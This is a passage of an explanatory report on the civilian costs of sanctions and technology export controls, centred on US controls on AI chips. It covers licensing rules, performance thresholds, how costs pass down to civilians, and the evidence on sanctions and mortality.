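# Civilian costs of sanctions and technology export controls, and how to limit them in controls on AI compute

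## What technology denial is, and what AI compute controls now restrict

A technology denial regime is a lasting set of rules by which one or more states keep specified technology from a country, a group or a use. Governments run such regimes for nuclear materials, missile parts, the ingredients of chemical weapons, jet-engine know-how and encryption, and since October 2022 the United States has run one for the chips used to train and run AI. The aim is usually to weaken a military by denying it the technology. But most of the technology has civilian buyers too, so a restriction can raise prices or slow research for people with no military connection, sometimes in countries it was not aimed at. The state that imposes a restriction is the sender, the state it aims at is the target, and any other state that feels the effects is a third country.

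Governments deny technology with two legal tools, sanctions and export controls. Sanctions restrict trade, finance, travel or arms to change or punish another government's conduct. Export controls prohibit sending certain goods, software or know-how out of a country, or passing them on abroad, without a licence. In principle, sanctions end when the conduct does, while an export control lasts as long as the item looks dangerous in the wrong hands. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, a briefing for the US Congress, the Treasury administers sanctions, the State Department licenses arms, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In practice the two tools overlap, because Washington also uses export controls to cut trade with countries under sanctions,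 such as Cuba and Iran.

A rule on dual-use chips cannot affect only military users, as Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card shows. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, sold the card to people who play video games, but it also suits AI models because both need a vast number of simple calculations done at once. When the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in late 2023, the card's theoretical AI performance put it over the limit, and the restriction on its sale to China took effect on 17 November, the hardware writer Jarred Walton reported. The card is the same whether the buyer is a teenager in Chengdu or a weapons laboratory. Officials can ask who the buyer is, but the restriction applies to everybody because buyers resell, and diversion (the passing of a lawfully exported item to a forbidden user or use) leaves no mark on the hardware. The civilian share,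 the part of a denied item's use that would have been civilian, is surely large for a gaming card but much harder to guess for a chip that only data centres buy.

### How a US licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports. Its Commerce Control List has ten categories and gives each item a classification number; advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Exporters use the number and the destination to find out whether a shipment needs a licence. Nearly all US-origin goods fall under the bureau's regulations, even if they are not on the list. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials may block the export of an unlisted product if it is going to a military use or to an organisation involved in weapons proliferation.

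Within nine days of an exporter's application, the Commerce Department must grant or deny the licence, return the application, ask for more information or refer the case to the State, Defense or Energy Department. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. The whole procedure, including any disputes, should finish within 90 days.

The review policy matters more than how long the review takes. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter faces some paperwork and delay. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant can give them a reason not to, which comes close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials start with neither presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied a presumption of denial to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption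 of approval to most other destinations on its list.

Officials can also restrict individual firms through the Entity List, which names foreign firms and organisations that cannot receive specified items without a licence. A committee of four departments decides who goes on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) explains how a firm can be listed because its government delays an American inspection. After 60 days, the firm due for inspection goes on a watch list, the Unverified List. If its government still does not cooperate, a further 60-day process can put the firm on the Entity List.

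The 2018 export control law allows up to 20 years in prison for each violation, and civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These penalties encourage overcompliance, in which banks, shippers or suppliers refuse trade that the rules allow because they fear being punished. One commenter on the 2022 chip rules warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that smaller firms that could not understand the text would hold back lawful exports to be safe. The bureau disagreed that the rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified the entry for AI chips.

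The foreign direct product rule extends these controls beyond goods from the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an AI chip made abroad falls under US export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a piece of equipment essential to production there, is such a product. For example, if a European company designs a chip with American software and a Taiwanese factory makes it on machines of American design, the seller needs a US licence to sell it to a buyer in China, even though no American company takes part in the sale. Nearly every advanced chip meets the test because each depends on American technology at some stage, as Shivam Kumar, an Indian law student, observes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026).

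The rule for AI chips now applies to every destination in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Whether a sale needs a licence still depends on where the chip goes and who receives it. According to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), the most advanced chips need a licence whenever the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country. So a Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt is in much the same position as one in Shanghai.

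### What the chip rules measure

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and most of it comes from accelerators, chips that specialise in doing one kind of arithmetic many times in parallel. The commonest are graphics processing units, or GPUs. The work of an AI model comes down largely to multiplying grids of numbers, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain, and a GPU does a great many of these multiplications side by side. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US government's measure of how fast a chip can do them:

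$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MAC} \times b$$

Here MAC is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. Manufacturers usually advertise a speed that already counts both, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* gives the example of AMD's MI325X, which does 1,300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers: 1,300 × 16 = 20,800. Because the score includes the bit length, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

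TPP measures only a chip's speed, so whoever sets a threshold has to guess which civilian products will exceed it, and the guesses have needed revision. The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China, which were nearly the same as its best chips but had slower links. In 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needs a licence if it is dense enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials probably added the density test because they feared Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips, but a limit of 1,600 alone would have covered consumer gaming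 chips.

The controls could cover ordinary computer processors next. The bureau left them off the list of chip types it meant to control, but CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that the rules require a licence for any processor that passes the thresholds. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years. If ordinary processors improve at a similar pace, a fixed threshold will cover more civilian products each year until regulators raise it.

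### From CoCom to the chip controls

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The affected states had no part in this bloc instrument, and its controls also had civilian costs. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, included more states, published its control lists and reviewed them regularly. Kumar, writing on Völkerrechtsblog, considers this a real but limited improvement. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, and since invading Ukraine in 2022 Russia has in effect blocked new controls on technologies such as advanced semiconductors. The United States therefore restricted chips on its own, then sought matching measures from a few partners, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. The foreign direct product rule partly replaces multilateral agreement,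 since it lets Washington license what a Taiwanese factory sells without first persuading Taiwan. It also removes a check, because a country acting alone doesn't have to convince others that an item is worth controlling.

The main US decisions on chips so far are these:

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for advanced AI chips going to China, and for the equipment and American expertise that help factories there to make advanced chips.
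- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the performance test, extended the licence requirement to more countries and applied it to firms with parent companies in China or another arms-embargoed state, wherever the firms themselves were.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers for access to AI chips.
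- May 2025: Two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule.
- January 2026: With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to conditions.
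- November 2026: A new rule required licences for chips in data centres that give companies from arms-embargoed countries significant remote access (use of the chips over a network, without owning them), added licence requirements for five third countries and formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text of the last of these to the National Security Council and the Treasury, the department that administers sanctions. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

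The amount of computing performance these decisions withhold has varied widely. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip on the US market in 2025 with the fastest that the company could export under each set of rules. The American chip was 3.54 times as fast under the 2022 thresholds and 23.6 times as fast under those of 2025. The ratio fell back to 3.54 once Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers. The calculation assumes that the controls work and that no rival sells a comparable chip, and it does not measure the harm to civilians.

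### Who pays

Suppose US officials refuse a licence for a thousand Nvidia accelerators ordered by a Chinese cloud company. The Chinese army may lose computing time it would have rented, and Nvidia loses the sale. The cloud company turns to its next-best option, which might be an older chip, a Huawei chip, or computing rented in Malaysia. If that option is slower or more expensive, a hospital that uses the company's servers to read scans may wait longer or pay more. If Washington then blocks the rentals too, a Malaysian data centre loses a customer.

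In economics, the incidence of a cost means who ends up bearing it, even if the rule names someone else. The cost of technology denial may fall on militaries, firms or ordinary people, in the restricted country or elsewhere. Working out who bears it requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the restriction, because a restriction does not deprive a hospital of computing it would never have bought.

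Defenders of narrow controls answer that the burden falls mostly on the intended targets, because if a rule covers only the fastest chips, most civilians can buy slightly slower ones and hardly notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its 2022 rules as a "calibrated approach" that covered a few cutting-edge technologies and would not unduly interfere with ordinary trade. McGuire (2025), who worked on these policies at the White House and the State Department, told a congressional subcommittee that chip controls were among the most powerful tools the United States had in its technological competition with China.

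Critics of sanctions expect nearly the opposite. Citing broad embargoes, they argue that a government under pressure supplies its army first and leaves households to absorb the shortage. They also argue that humanitarian exemptions, which permit trade or aid that meets basic civilian needs, do little good when banks and shippers overcomply. How far this applies to AI accelerators is uncertain, since a shortage of them does not leave people hungry.

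The chip industry objects that export controls hurt firms in the country that imposes them. After the 2022 rules, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that they would damage American industry and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. If the warning is right, the target's army may still get its chips from other suppliers.

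In developing countries the complaint is about dependence as much as price. Kumar argues that rationing chips by tier rations the infrastructure of economic development, gives countries no forum in which to contest their place, and undercuts the right to development that the United Nations declared in 1986. Morrison Foerster mention protests from US partners and allies against the AI Diffusion Rule, and when the Commerce Department dropped the rule, it objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Controls affect rich allies too. In June 2026 the department told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access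 without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

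## First step: listing the routes by which denial reaches civilians

To estimate how much a restriction harms civilians, an assessor first needs a list of the ways the harm can reach them. There are eight main ones, some of which begin on the day the rule takes effect while others take years to appear.

1. Buyers lose the item itself. Officials refuse the licence, or the seller never applies for one, and the buyer goes without. Firms and laboratories with orders outstanding feel this at once, while those that have just taken a delivery may not notice until they want to expand. Stocks can postpone the harm less than one might expect. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports that had made up 36% of the value of Russia's imports. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, found that Russian firms that had relied on these goods lost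 14% of their revenue relative to similar firms, and that the loss was about as large in the first year as in the second.

2. Buyers switch to their next-best alternative, which is worse or dearer. Importers pay first, and soon. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, calculate that Russia's import prices jumped 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. They also found that Russia's new suppliers were in cheaper countries, which suggests that the replacements were of lower quality. A price index misses that part of the loss.

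3. Buyers wait while officials decide. In 1993 the US Commerce Department took 10 days on average over licences that it decided alone and 49 days over those it referred to other departments, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress. A buyer with a deadline or a broken machine suffers first, within days or weeks. Some customers go to a country with lighter rules instead, or never ask. Licence records contain no trace of those lost sales, so a low refusal rate proves little.

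4. The target government loses tax revenue and foreign currency. If other countries stop buying its oil, for instance, it has less money for clinics and fewer dollars for imported medicine. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) give both as reasons why sanctions can raise death rates. They estimated a larger rise in infant deaths after seven years than in the first three, though the margins of error overlap. People who depend on public services are the first to feel it. Chip controls should do little harm this way, because the target can still sell its own goods, unless the missing chips shrink an industry that earns foreign currency.

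5. Suppliers overcomply, refusing trade that the rules allow. They can start as soon as officials announce a rule. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that once Washington had put an American supplier's Chinese customers under export controls, the supplier was more likely to drop other Chinese customers too, including ones the controls did not cover. Suppliers also avoid new Chinese customers in case they pass goods on to restricted firms, the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note in their summary of the research. Japanese suppliers moved exports to less risky destinations, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU. So the first to suffer may be firms that no official has accused of anything, or patients, when banks refuse lawful payments for medicine.

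6. Firms that never handled the item lose inputs and growth. Most goods on dual-use lists are things that other industries use in production, as Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, point out, so a shortage travels along the supply chain. In Russia, a firm whose domestic supplier had depended on sanctioned imports suffered an extra loss of revenue more than half as large as the direct one, Egorov and colleagues found. Workers and customers of such firms can feel this within a year or two. Slower growth in productivity takes longer to appear. Some of it may never appear, because export controls can also push firms in the target country to do more research of their own.

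7. The target retaliates. China, for example, built up its own export controls in response to American ones, as China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of China researchers, describes. Factories that rely on the target's materials suffer first, in the sender country or its allies. This may take years if the target must first write the law and only days if it has one ready. It can even happen before the restriction starts. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, a review of cases since 1688, observe that a government that expects an economic attack can respond in advance.

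8. Exporters lose sales, and with them research money and jobs. Shareholders feel it first, since share prices can fall on the day of the announcement. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a revision of their earlier paper, found that American suppliers stopped selling to restricted Chinese firms but struggled to find other customers, and lost $130 billion in market value. Research suffers later. American makers of machine tools earned about 34% of their revenue abroad in 1992, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that individual firms depended on exports to pay for development and modernisation.

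An assessor who adds these costs together can easily count the same loss twice. A cloud company that buys a slower chip loses only the difference in value between that chip and the one it wanted. If it then charges a hospital more, it passes on part of that loss, so the hospital's higher bill does not increase the total.

Early figures can also understate the costs. Broadberry and Harrison describe how an economy under attack first uses up its stocks, finds substitutes and cuts the least important uses, so the attack seems to have almost no effect. But each of these measures costs something and leaves less room for further adjustment. In the cases they review, the costs built up gradually, and none of the attacks succeeded at once. An assessor who stops counting after six months would record the higher import prices but miss most of the later costs.

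### Who ends up paying a higher price

The person who pays a cost first can often pass it on. Economists who study taxes have a rule for how much: the side of the market that can less easily walk away pays more. They measure how easily each side can do so by its elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity it buys or sells changes when the price changes by 1%. For a cost that restrictions add to each sale, the share that buyers bear is

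$$\text{buyers' share} = \frac{e_S}{e_S + e_D}$$

where $e_S$ is the elasticity of supply and $e_D$ the elasticity of demand, without its minus sign. The formula follows from the fact that buyers and sellers must end up trading the same quantity. If the added cost is $t$ and buyers pay $x$ more than before, sellers receive $t - x$ less. Demand falls in proportion to $e_D x$ and supply in proportion to $e_S(t - x)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $x$ gives the share above.

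Suppose a server used to sell for $200,000, and getting it through intermediaries adds $10,000 to its cost. If the elasticity of supply is 2 and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, buyers bear 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, of the added cost, which is $8,000, and sellers bear the other $2,000. Buyers now pay 4% more and buy 2% fewer servers, while sellers receive 1% less and offer 2% fewer, so supply still matches demand.

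These elasticities are made up, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a good domestic chip came on the market and the elasticity of demand rose to 4, buyers would bear only a third of the cost, about $3,300. Buyers usually have few alternatives just after a restriction starts and more once rivals have had a few years to build them, which is one reason to repeat the calculation over time.

The buyer in this example is a cloud company, which can pass some of the cost on to its customers. If the market for its services has the same elasticities, its customers bear 80% of the $8,000, or $6,400, and the company bears the other $1,600. Those customers may pass some of their share on to their own customers. The assessor has to follow the cost until it reaches someone with no customers to pass it on to.

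The formula applies to markets where sellers compete, but a restriction can itself remove competitors. Emlinger and Lefebvre compared Russian import prices for the same products from the same countries before and after the invasion, and found an average rise of 13%. Transport and insurance explained only about 3%. They conclude that most of the rest was profit, because suppliers who stayed in the Russian market could raise their margins once Western firms had left. In such a market, prices can rise by more than the added cost. The formula also covers only the servers that people still buy. For people who give up on buying one, the assessor has to value what they go without.

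### Why the army may lose less than its share

Suppose a country imports 1,000 accelerators a year, of which its army uses 400 and civilians 600, and a restriction cuts the supply to 700. If the loss were proportional to use, the army would lose 120 and civilians 180. But the government can serve the army first, in which case the army keeps its 400 and civilians lose 300, half of what they had. As long as the government can move accelerators between users, the army need not lose any until the shortfall exceeds the 600 that civilians were using. So the army's 40% share of imports before the restriction does not mean it bears 40% of the loss.

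Broadberry and Harrison call this the displacement effect. They found it in every case they studied, whether the attacker targeted the whole economy or only what the regime needed. A government under pressure could tax, print money and coerce, and it used these powers to compensate its own people and enterprises at everyone else's expense. In Rhodesia and South Africa, white governments under sanctions pushed a large part of the cost onto African workers.

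This works because even vital goods have many uses that are not vital. The economist Mançur Olson showed this with the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's supply. American bombers largely destroyed them in 1943, but German weapons production hardly fell. According to a column on VoxEU, German industry had been using ball bearings in many machines where plain bearings would do, so it switched those machines to plain bearings and kept the ball bearings for the few uses that needed them.

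The case studies establish the pattern but don't measure the share of a shortage that civilians bear, and some of the hardship has other causes. German civilians went hungry in the First World War partly because of the Allied blockade. But Germany lost three to five times as much food from its own farms as it lost in imports, because the army had taken men and horses from the farms and the war industries had taken their fertiliser. Broadberry and Harrison conclude that the blockade added a smaller burden to the one Germany's own war effort had already imposed. An assessor who blamed the blockade for all of the hunger would be ignoring the hunger that Germany would have suffered without it.

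Studies of Russia come closer to a measurement. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that other countries fully replaced the lost Western supply for 73% of strategic products, which Russia uses in its weapons, but for only 37% of sanctioned products in general. Egorov and colleagues found that total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%, while imports of critical weapons components did not fall significantly. Both results are consistent with a government that supplies its army first, but they do not prove that it took goods from civilians, since it may have tried harder to import what the army needed. The price of strategic products rose by 122%, and taxpayers or other public services have to cover the difference.

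There is also direct evidence of civilian goods in weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the US commerce secretary testified that Ukrainians had reported capturing Russian equipment full of chips from dishwashers and refrigerators. Chatham House expects Russia's arms industry to rely more on dual-use and sometimes purely civilian technology.

But Russia did not shield its whole arms industry. Egorov and colleagues used public procurement records to identify firms that had ever had military contracts. Sanctions cut these firms' access to the banned imports about as much as other firms', and their output fell by a similar proportion. So the state seems to have protected a short list of components and left many of its military suppliers without help. An assessor should not assume that the army loses nothing.

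Alekseev and Lin model trade with the army as a separate buyer, which the government pays for by taxing households. In their illustration, about 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports to China ends up with the Chinese military, and about 10 cents returns to the United States inside electronics. The 20 cents shows who uses the chips before a restriction, not who would go without them afterwards, because a government that cares enough about its army can tax households more and buy the same chips at a higher price.

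In a simulated conflict between the United States and China, trade restrictions had twice the effect if military stockpiles had run out, and half the effect if goods could travel through third countries. In practice, goods do travel this way. *Dodging Trade Sanctions?* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) found that after the invasion of Ukraine, countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods there.

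Displacement fails when civilians have nothing suitable to give up. Olson's example was German fuel. Germany lost access to Romania's oilfields in August 1944, and Allied bombing had cut its synthetic-fuel output below its consumption. No large civilian reserve was left to take, and by December the army's plans for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel. A poor country may reach this point sooner because it has fewer inessential uses to cut.

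It can also fail when civilians use a different version of the item. Military chips have to withstand high temperatures. Russia has struggled to buy such chips, and according to the Carnegie Endowment it fits ordinary ones with heat sinks and thick insulation instead. The army gets these chips from civilian supply, but it needs extra parts to use them and may lose some performance.

For AI accelerators, the assessor should find out how many suitable chips civilians in the target country already have. A government can easily shift computing from civilians to the army by ordering data centres to run the army's work first, without moving any hardware. A country whose cloud companies own hundreds of thousands of good accelerators can therefore shield its army from the controls for a long time by taking computing from civilians. If a restriction has kept the newest chips out from the start, the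 army has no civilian stock of them to take and must use older chips too.

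## Evidence from broad sanctions: deaths, poverty and who is spared

Death is the gravest civilian cost that researchers have tried to measure, and nearly all their evidence comes from sanctions on whole economies. These sanctions can cut a government's income, food imports and access to banks all at once, which a chip control does not. The research is still useful for designing chip controls because it shows which restrictions have harmed civilians most and how reliable the estimates are.

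The harm that sanctions do to civilians is hard to measure, mainly because governments impose them on countries already in trouble. A coup or civil war can lead to sanctions and also kill people directly, so anyone who simply compares sanctioned countries with peaceful ones will wrongly attribute those deaths to the sanctions.

### The 2025 mortality study

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) examines death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It counts a country as sanctioned in any year when the United States, the European Union or the United Nations had sanctions on it. It compares each country's sanctioned years with its other years, adjusting for worldwide trends and for differences in income, girls' schooling, war and democracy.

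Sanctions raised death rates by 8.4 log points for children under five (95% interval 3.9 to 13.0) and by 2.4 log points for people aged 60 to 80 (0.9 to 4.0). A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of the death rate, so small values are close to percentages. A rise of 8.4 log points is about 8.8%.

The authors used four methods to check that sanctions caused the extra deaths:

- Entropy balancing gives more weight to unsanctioned cases that resemble the sanctioned ones, until the two groups match on average in income, war and the other traits in the data. It cannot correct for traits that nobody measured.
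- Event studies follow death rates before and after sanctions begin. In the three years before, the authors found no detectable difference. Afterwards infant mortality under economic sanctions rose by 5.9 log points in the first three years and by 10.0 from the seventh year on. This method can mislead if people react to sanctions before they start, or if another disaster strikes at the same time.
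- Granger causality tests, which take their name from the economist Clive Granger, check the order of events. Past and current sanctions predicted death rates, but future sanctions did not. If rising death rates had brought on the sanctions, future sanctions should have predicted them.
- Instrumental variables are things that make sanctions more likely but should not affect deaths in any other way. The authors used votes in the UN General Assembly. A country that votes very differently from the United States and Europe is more likely to face their sanctions, and its votes do not kill anyone.

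The last method gave much larger effects. For children under five it put the rise at 26 log points, three times the balanced estimate. A government that votes against Washington may also run its economy badly, which would inflate the result. The effect stayed significant in most versions that added measures of trade and economic policy to test for this. Still, the gap between the estimates is wide, and the results are much more consistent on the direction of the effect than on its size.

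Unilateral sanctions, which the United States or the European Union impose without a UN regime, raised under-five mortality by an estimated 6.9 log points. So of every 1,000 children under five who died in a country under such sanctions, about 1,000 × (1 − $e^{-0.069}$), or 67, would otherwise have lived. The same calculation, summed over all ages and countries for 2012–21, gives an estimated 564,258 deaths a year (95% interval 367,838 to 760,677). That is 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries and more than five times the number of people who died in battle.

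The interval covers only statistical error. The estimate gives a year in a small sanctioned country the same weight as a year in a large one, but the authors apply the resulting average to the populations of both. If large countries cope better with sanctions, the total is too high.

### Arms embargoes and UN sanctions

The results most relevant to a narrow control are those for weapons sanctions, which restrict military goods and leave most other trade alone. The estimates for these sanctions were statistically significant for only two of seven age groups, infants and people aged 60 to 80. An estimate is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, which in practice means it is at least about twice its standard error.

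| Age group | Any sanctions | Weapons sanctions, estimated alone | Weapons sanctions, allowing for other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns (0–27 days) | 5.4 (2.1)* | 3.8 (3.3) | 2.1 (3.4) |
| Infants (under 1) | 8.1 (2.2)* | 8.3 (4.0)* | 3.4 (3.2) |
| Under 5 | 8.4 (2.3)* | 8.0 (4.3) | 2.8 (3.5) |
| 5–9 | 7.6 (2.8)* | 8.1 (5.5) | 4.3 (4.8) |
| 10–14 | 5.2 (2.4)* | 6.7 (4.8) | 3.2 (4.1) |
| 15–60 | 3.7 (1.4)* | 3.6 (2.0) | −0.3 (2.7) |
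| 60–80 | 2.4 (0.8)* | 3.8 (1.2)* | 2.4 (1.2)* |

The figures, from Rodríguez and colleagues, are increases in death rates in log points, with standard errors in brackets. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

Most of the estimates for weapons sanctions alone are about as large as those for sanctions in general but have wider margins of error, so their fewer asterisks don't show that arms embargoes are nearly harmless. The last column is better evidence on narrow controls. Countries under an arms embargo often face other sanctions too, and accounting for both in one calculation lowers the weapons estimate for under-five mortality from 8.0 to 2.8 log points, compared with 7.4 for all other sanctions. So most of the harm that seemed to come from arms embargoes probably came from the measures that accompanied them. However, the data fit a true effect of arms embargoes anywhere from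 a fall of 4 log points to a rise of almost 10.

The estimates for non-economic sanctions, a wider group that includes travel bans, are harder to explain. Estimated on their own, these sanctions raised under-five mortality by 8.4 log points, slightly more than economic sanctions did. When both kinds were estimated together, the non-economic effect was still 4.5 log points, just short of statistical significance. A travel ban on generals does not kill small children, so the method may still pick up some of the harm from the crises that provoked the sanctions. If it does, it also overstates the effect of economic sanctions.

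The authors calculated 14 estimates for UN sanctions, of which none was significant and six were negative. They suggest this is because public debate at the UN restrains its sanctions, the UN has tried harder in recent decades to spare civilians, and American sanctions do more damage because so much trade is conducted in dollars. But they warn against taking the result as proof that UN sanctions are safe. The UN estimate for under-five mortality is 0.2 log points with a standard error of 5.6, so a rise of 11 log points is possible.

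### Why another study found UN sanctions worse

*Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) found nearly the opposite. In 98 poorer countries between 1977 and 2012, an average episode of UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, and an average episode of US sanctions cut it by 0.4 to 0.5 years.

Gutmann and colleagues also used entropy balancing in a 2019 working paper. Male life expectancy was 14.7 years lower in countries under UN sanctions than in unsanctioned countries, but after balancing, they attributed only 1.2 of those years to the sanctions. They found no significant fall in life expectancy in countries that the UN or the United States had threatened but not sanctioned. This supports the view that UN sanctions themselves reduced life expectancy. The evidence that US sanctions did so is weaker, because their effect did not differ significantly from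 that of a threat.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Gutmann and colleagues had only 64 country-years of UN sanctions (one country for one year is a country-year), so a few countries could account for the result. The two teams also used different measures, one looking at life expectancy and the other at percentage changes in death rates. If sanctions caused ten more child deaths per 1,000 births, that would be a 7% rise in a country where 150 children in every 1,000 were already dying, but a 25% rise where 40 were. The loss in life expectancy would be similar in both. Countries under UN sanctions were the much poorer group, so a study of percentages will tend to find smaller effects there.

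The disagreement is also narrower than the headlines suggest. When Rodríguez and colleagues included UN and unilateral sanctions in the same model, the estimated effect on infant mortality was 9.0 log points for UN sanctions and 8.0 for unilateral sanctions, though the UN estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Earlier studies had disagreed in the same way. In *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023) compared Gutmann's result with a study of under-five deaths that found the opposite. They judged that the second study adjusted less well for differences between countries. After the 2025 paper appeared, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) asked for a direct comparison of sanctions imposed by different senders in a letter to the journal, *Beyond national resilience*.

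### Cuts in aid

Rodríguez and colleagues do not count aid suspensions as sanctions, but *The impact of aid sanctions on maternal and child mortality, 1990–2019* (Gibson, Wise and colleagues, 2025) examined 88 episodes in which donors cut aid to 67 low- and middle-income countries after coups, wars or human rights abuses. Health aid fell by about 17%. Infant deaths rose by 3.1%, under-five deaths by 3.6% and maternal deaths by 6.4%, although the uncertainty range for under-five deaths includes zero.

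Gary Darmstadt, a co-author, told Think Global Health that mothers fared worst because community workers can give antibiotics to a sick child, but a woman bleeding after childbirth needs a skilled professional in a working clinic. Aid cuts block no goods, but they still cause deaths by taking away the money that keeps clinics open.

### Criticism, replies and the funder

The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank that campaigns against broad economic sanctions, funded the 2025 mortality study. CEPR's *Sanctions Are as Deadly as Armed Conflicts* identifies Weisbrot, one of the study's three authors, as its co-director. Rodríguez and colleagues state that CEPR had no direct role in writing the paper or deciding to submit it, but Weisbrot's position means the study was not fully independent of its funder. Rodríguez also declares that he runs a non-profit, Oil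 for Venezuela, and gives expert evidence in lawsuits about the country. However, the study's data are online, so anyone can rerun the analysis, and Gutmann's and Gibson's teams, which had no CEPR funding, also found that sanctions cause deaths. Their agreement makes it more likely that the harm is real, though it does not confirm the figure of 564,258.

Iran does not fit the averages well. In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (2026), the public-health researcher Reza Majdzadeh notes that the country has been under some of the longest and widest sanctions anywhere, yet its life expectancy shows no clear break when they tightened. He contributed to a study of 28 Iranian indicators over 20 years that found repeated trouble with the price and supply of medicines but no stable effect on many causes of death. He thinks the health system absorbed or delayed much of the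 harm.

The causes of economic decline have been most fiercely disputed in Venezuela, whose economy was collapsing before the heaviest American sanctions. In 2019 Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs blamed sanctions for the fall in oil production. CEPR's *Economists Use “Fuzzy Graphs” to Challenge Data on the Human Cost* reproduces a reply from the economist Ricardo Hausmann, who pointed to the government's dismissal of 20,000 workers in 2003 and its seizure of oil firms. More recently, Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles argued that most of the fall in income came before the sanctions and that the decline did not speed up afterwards. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela’s Collapse*, replied that both claims are false, and that even if they were true, the conclusion would hold only if one ignored the oil price. That price crashed from 2014 and then partly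 recovered. Without sanctions, an oil exporter would be expected to do better after the recovery, so even a steady rate of decline could conceal harm from sanctions.

### The Iraqi child deaths

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council imposed sweeping sanctions on the country, which imported about 70% of its food. In 1999 Unicef ran a large survey of child deaths there. In the centre and south, where the Iraqi government supplied the interviewers, the results suggested that deaths of children under five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. Unicef's director said that half a million fewer children would have died had the progress of the 1980s continued. A panel of independent experts reviewed the survey and found no problems.

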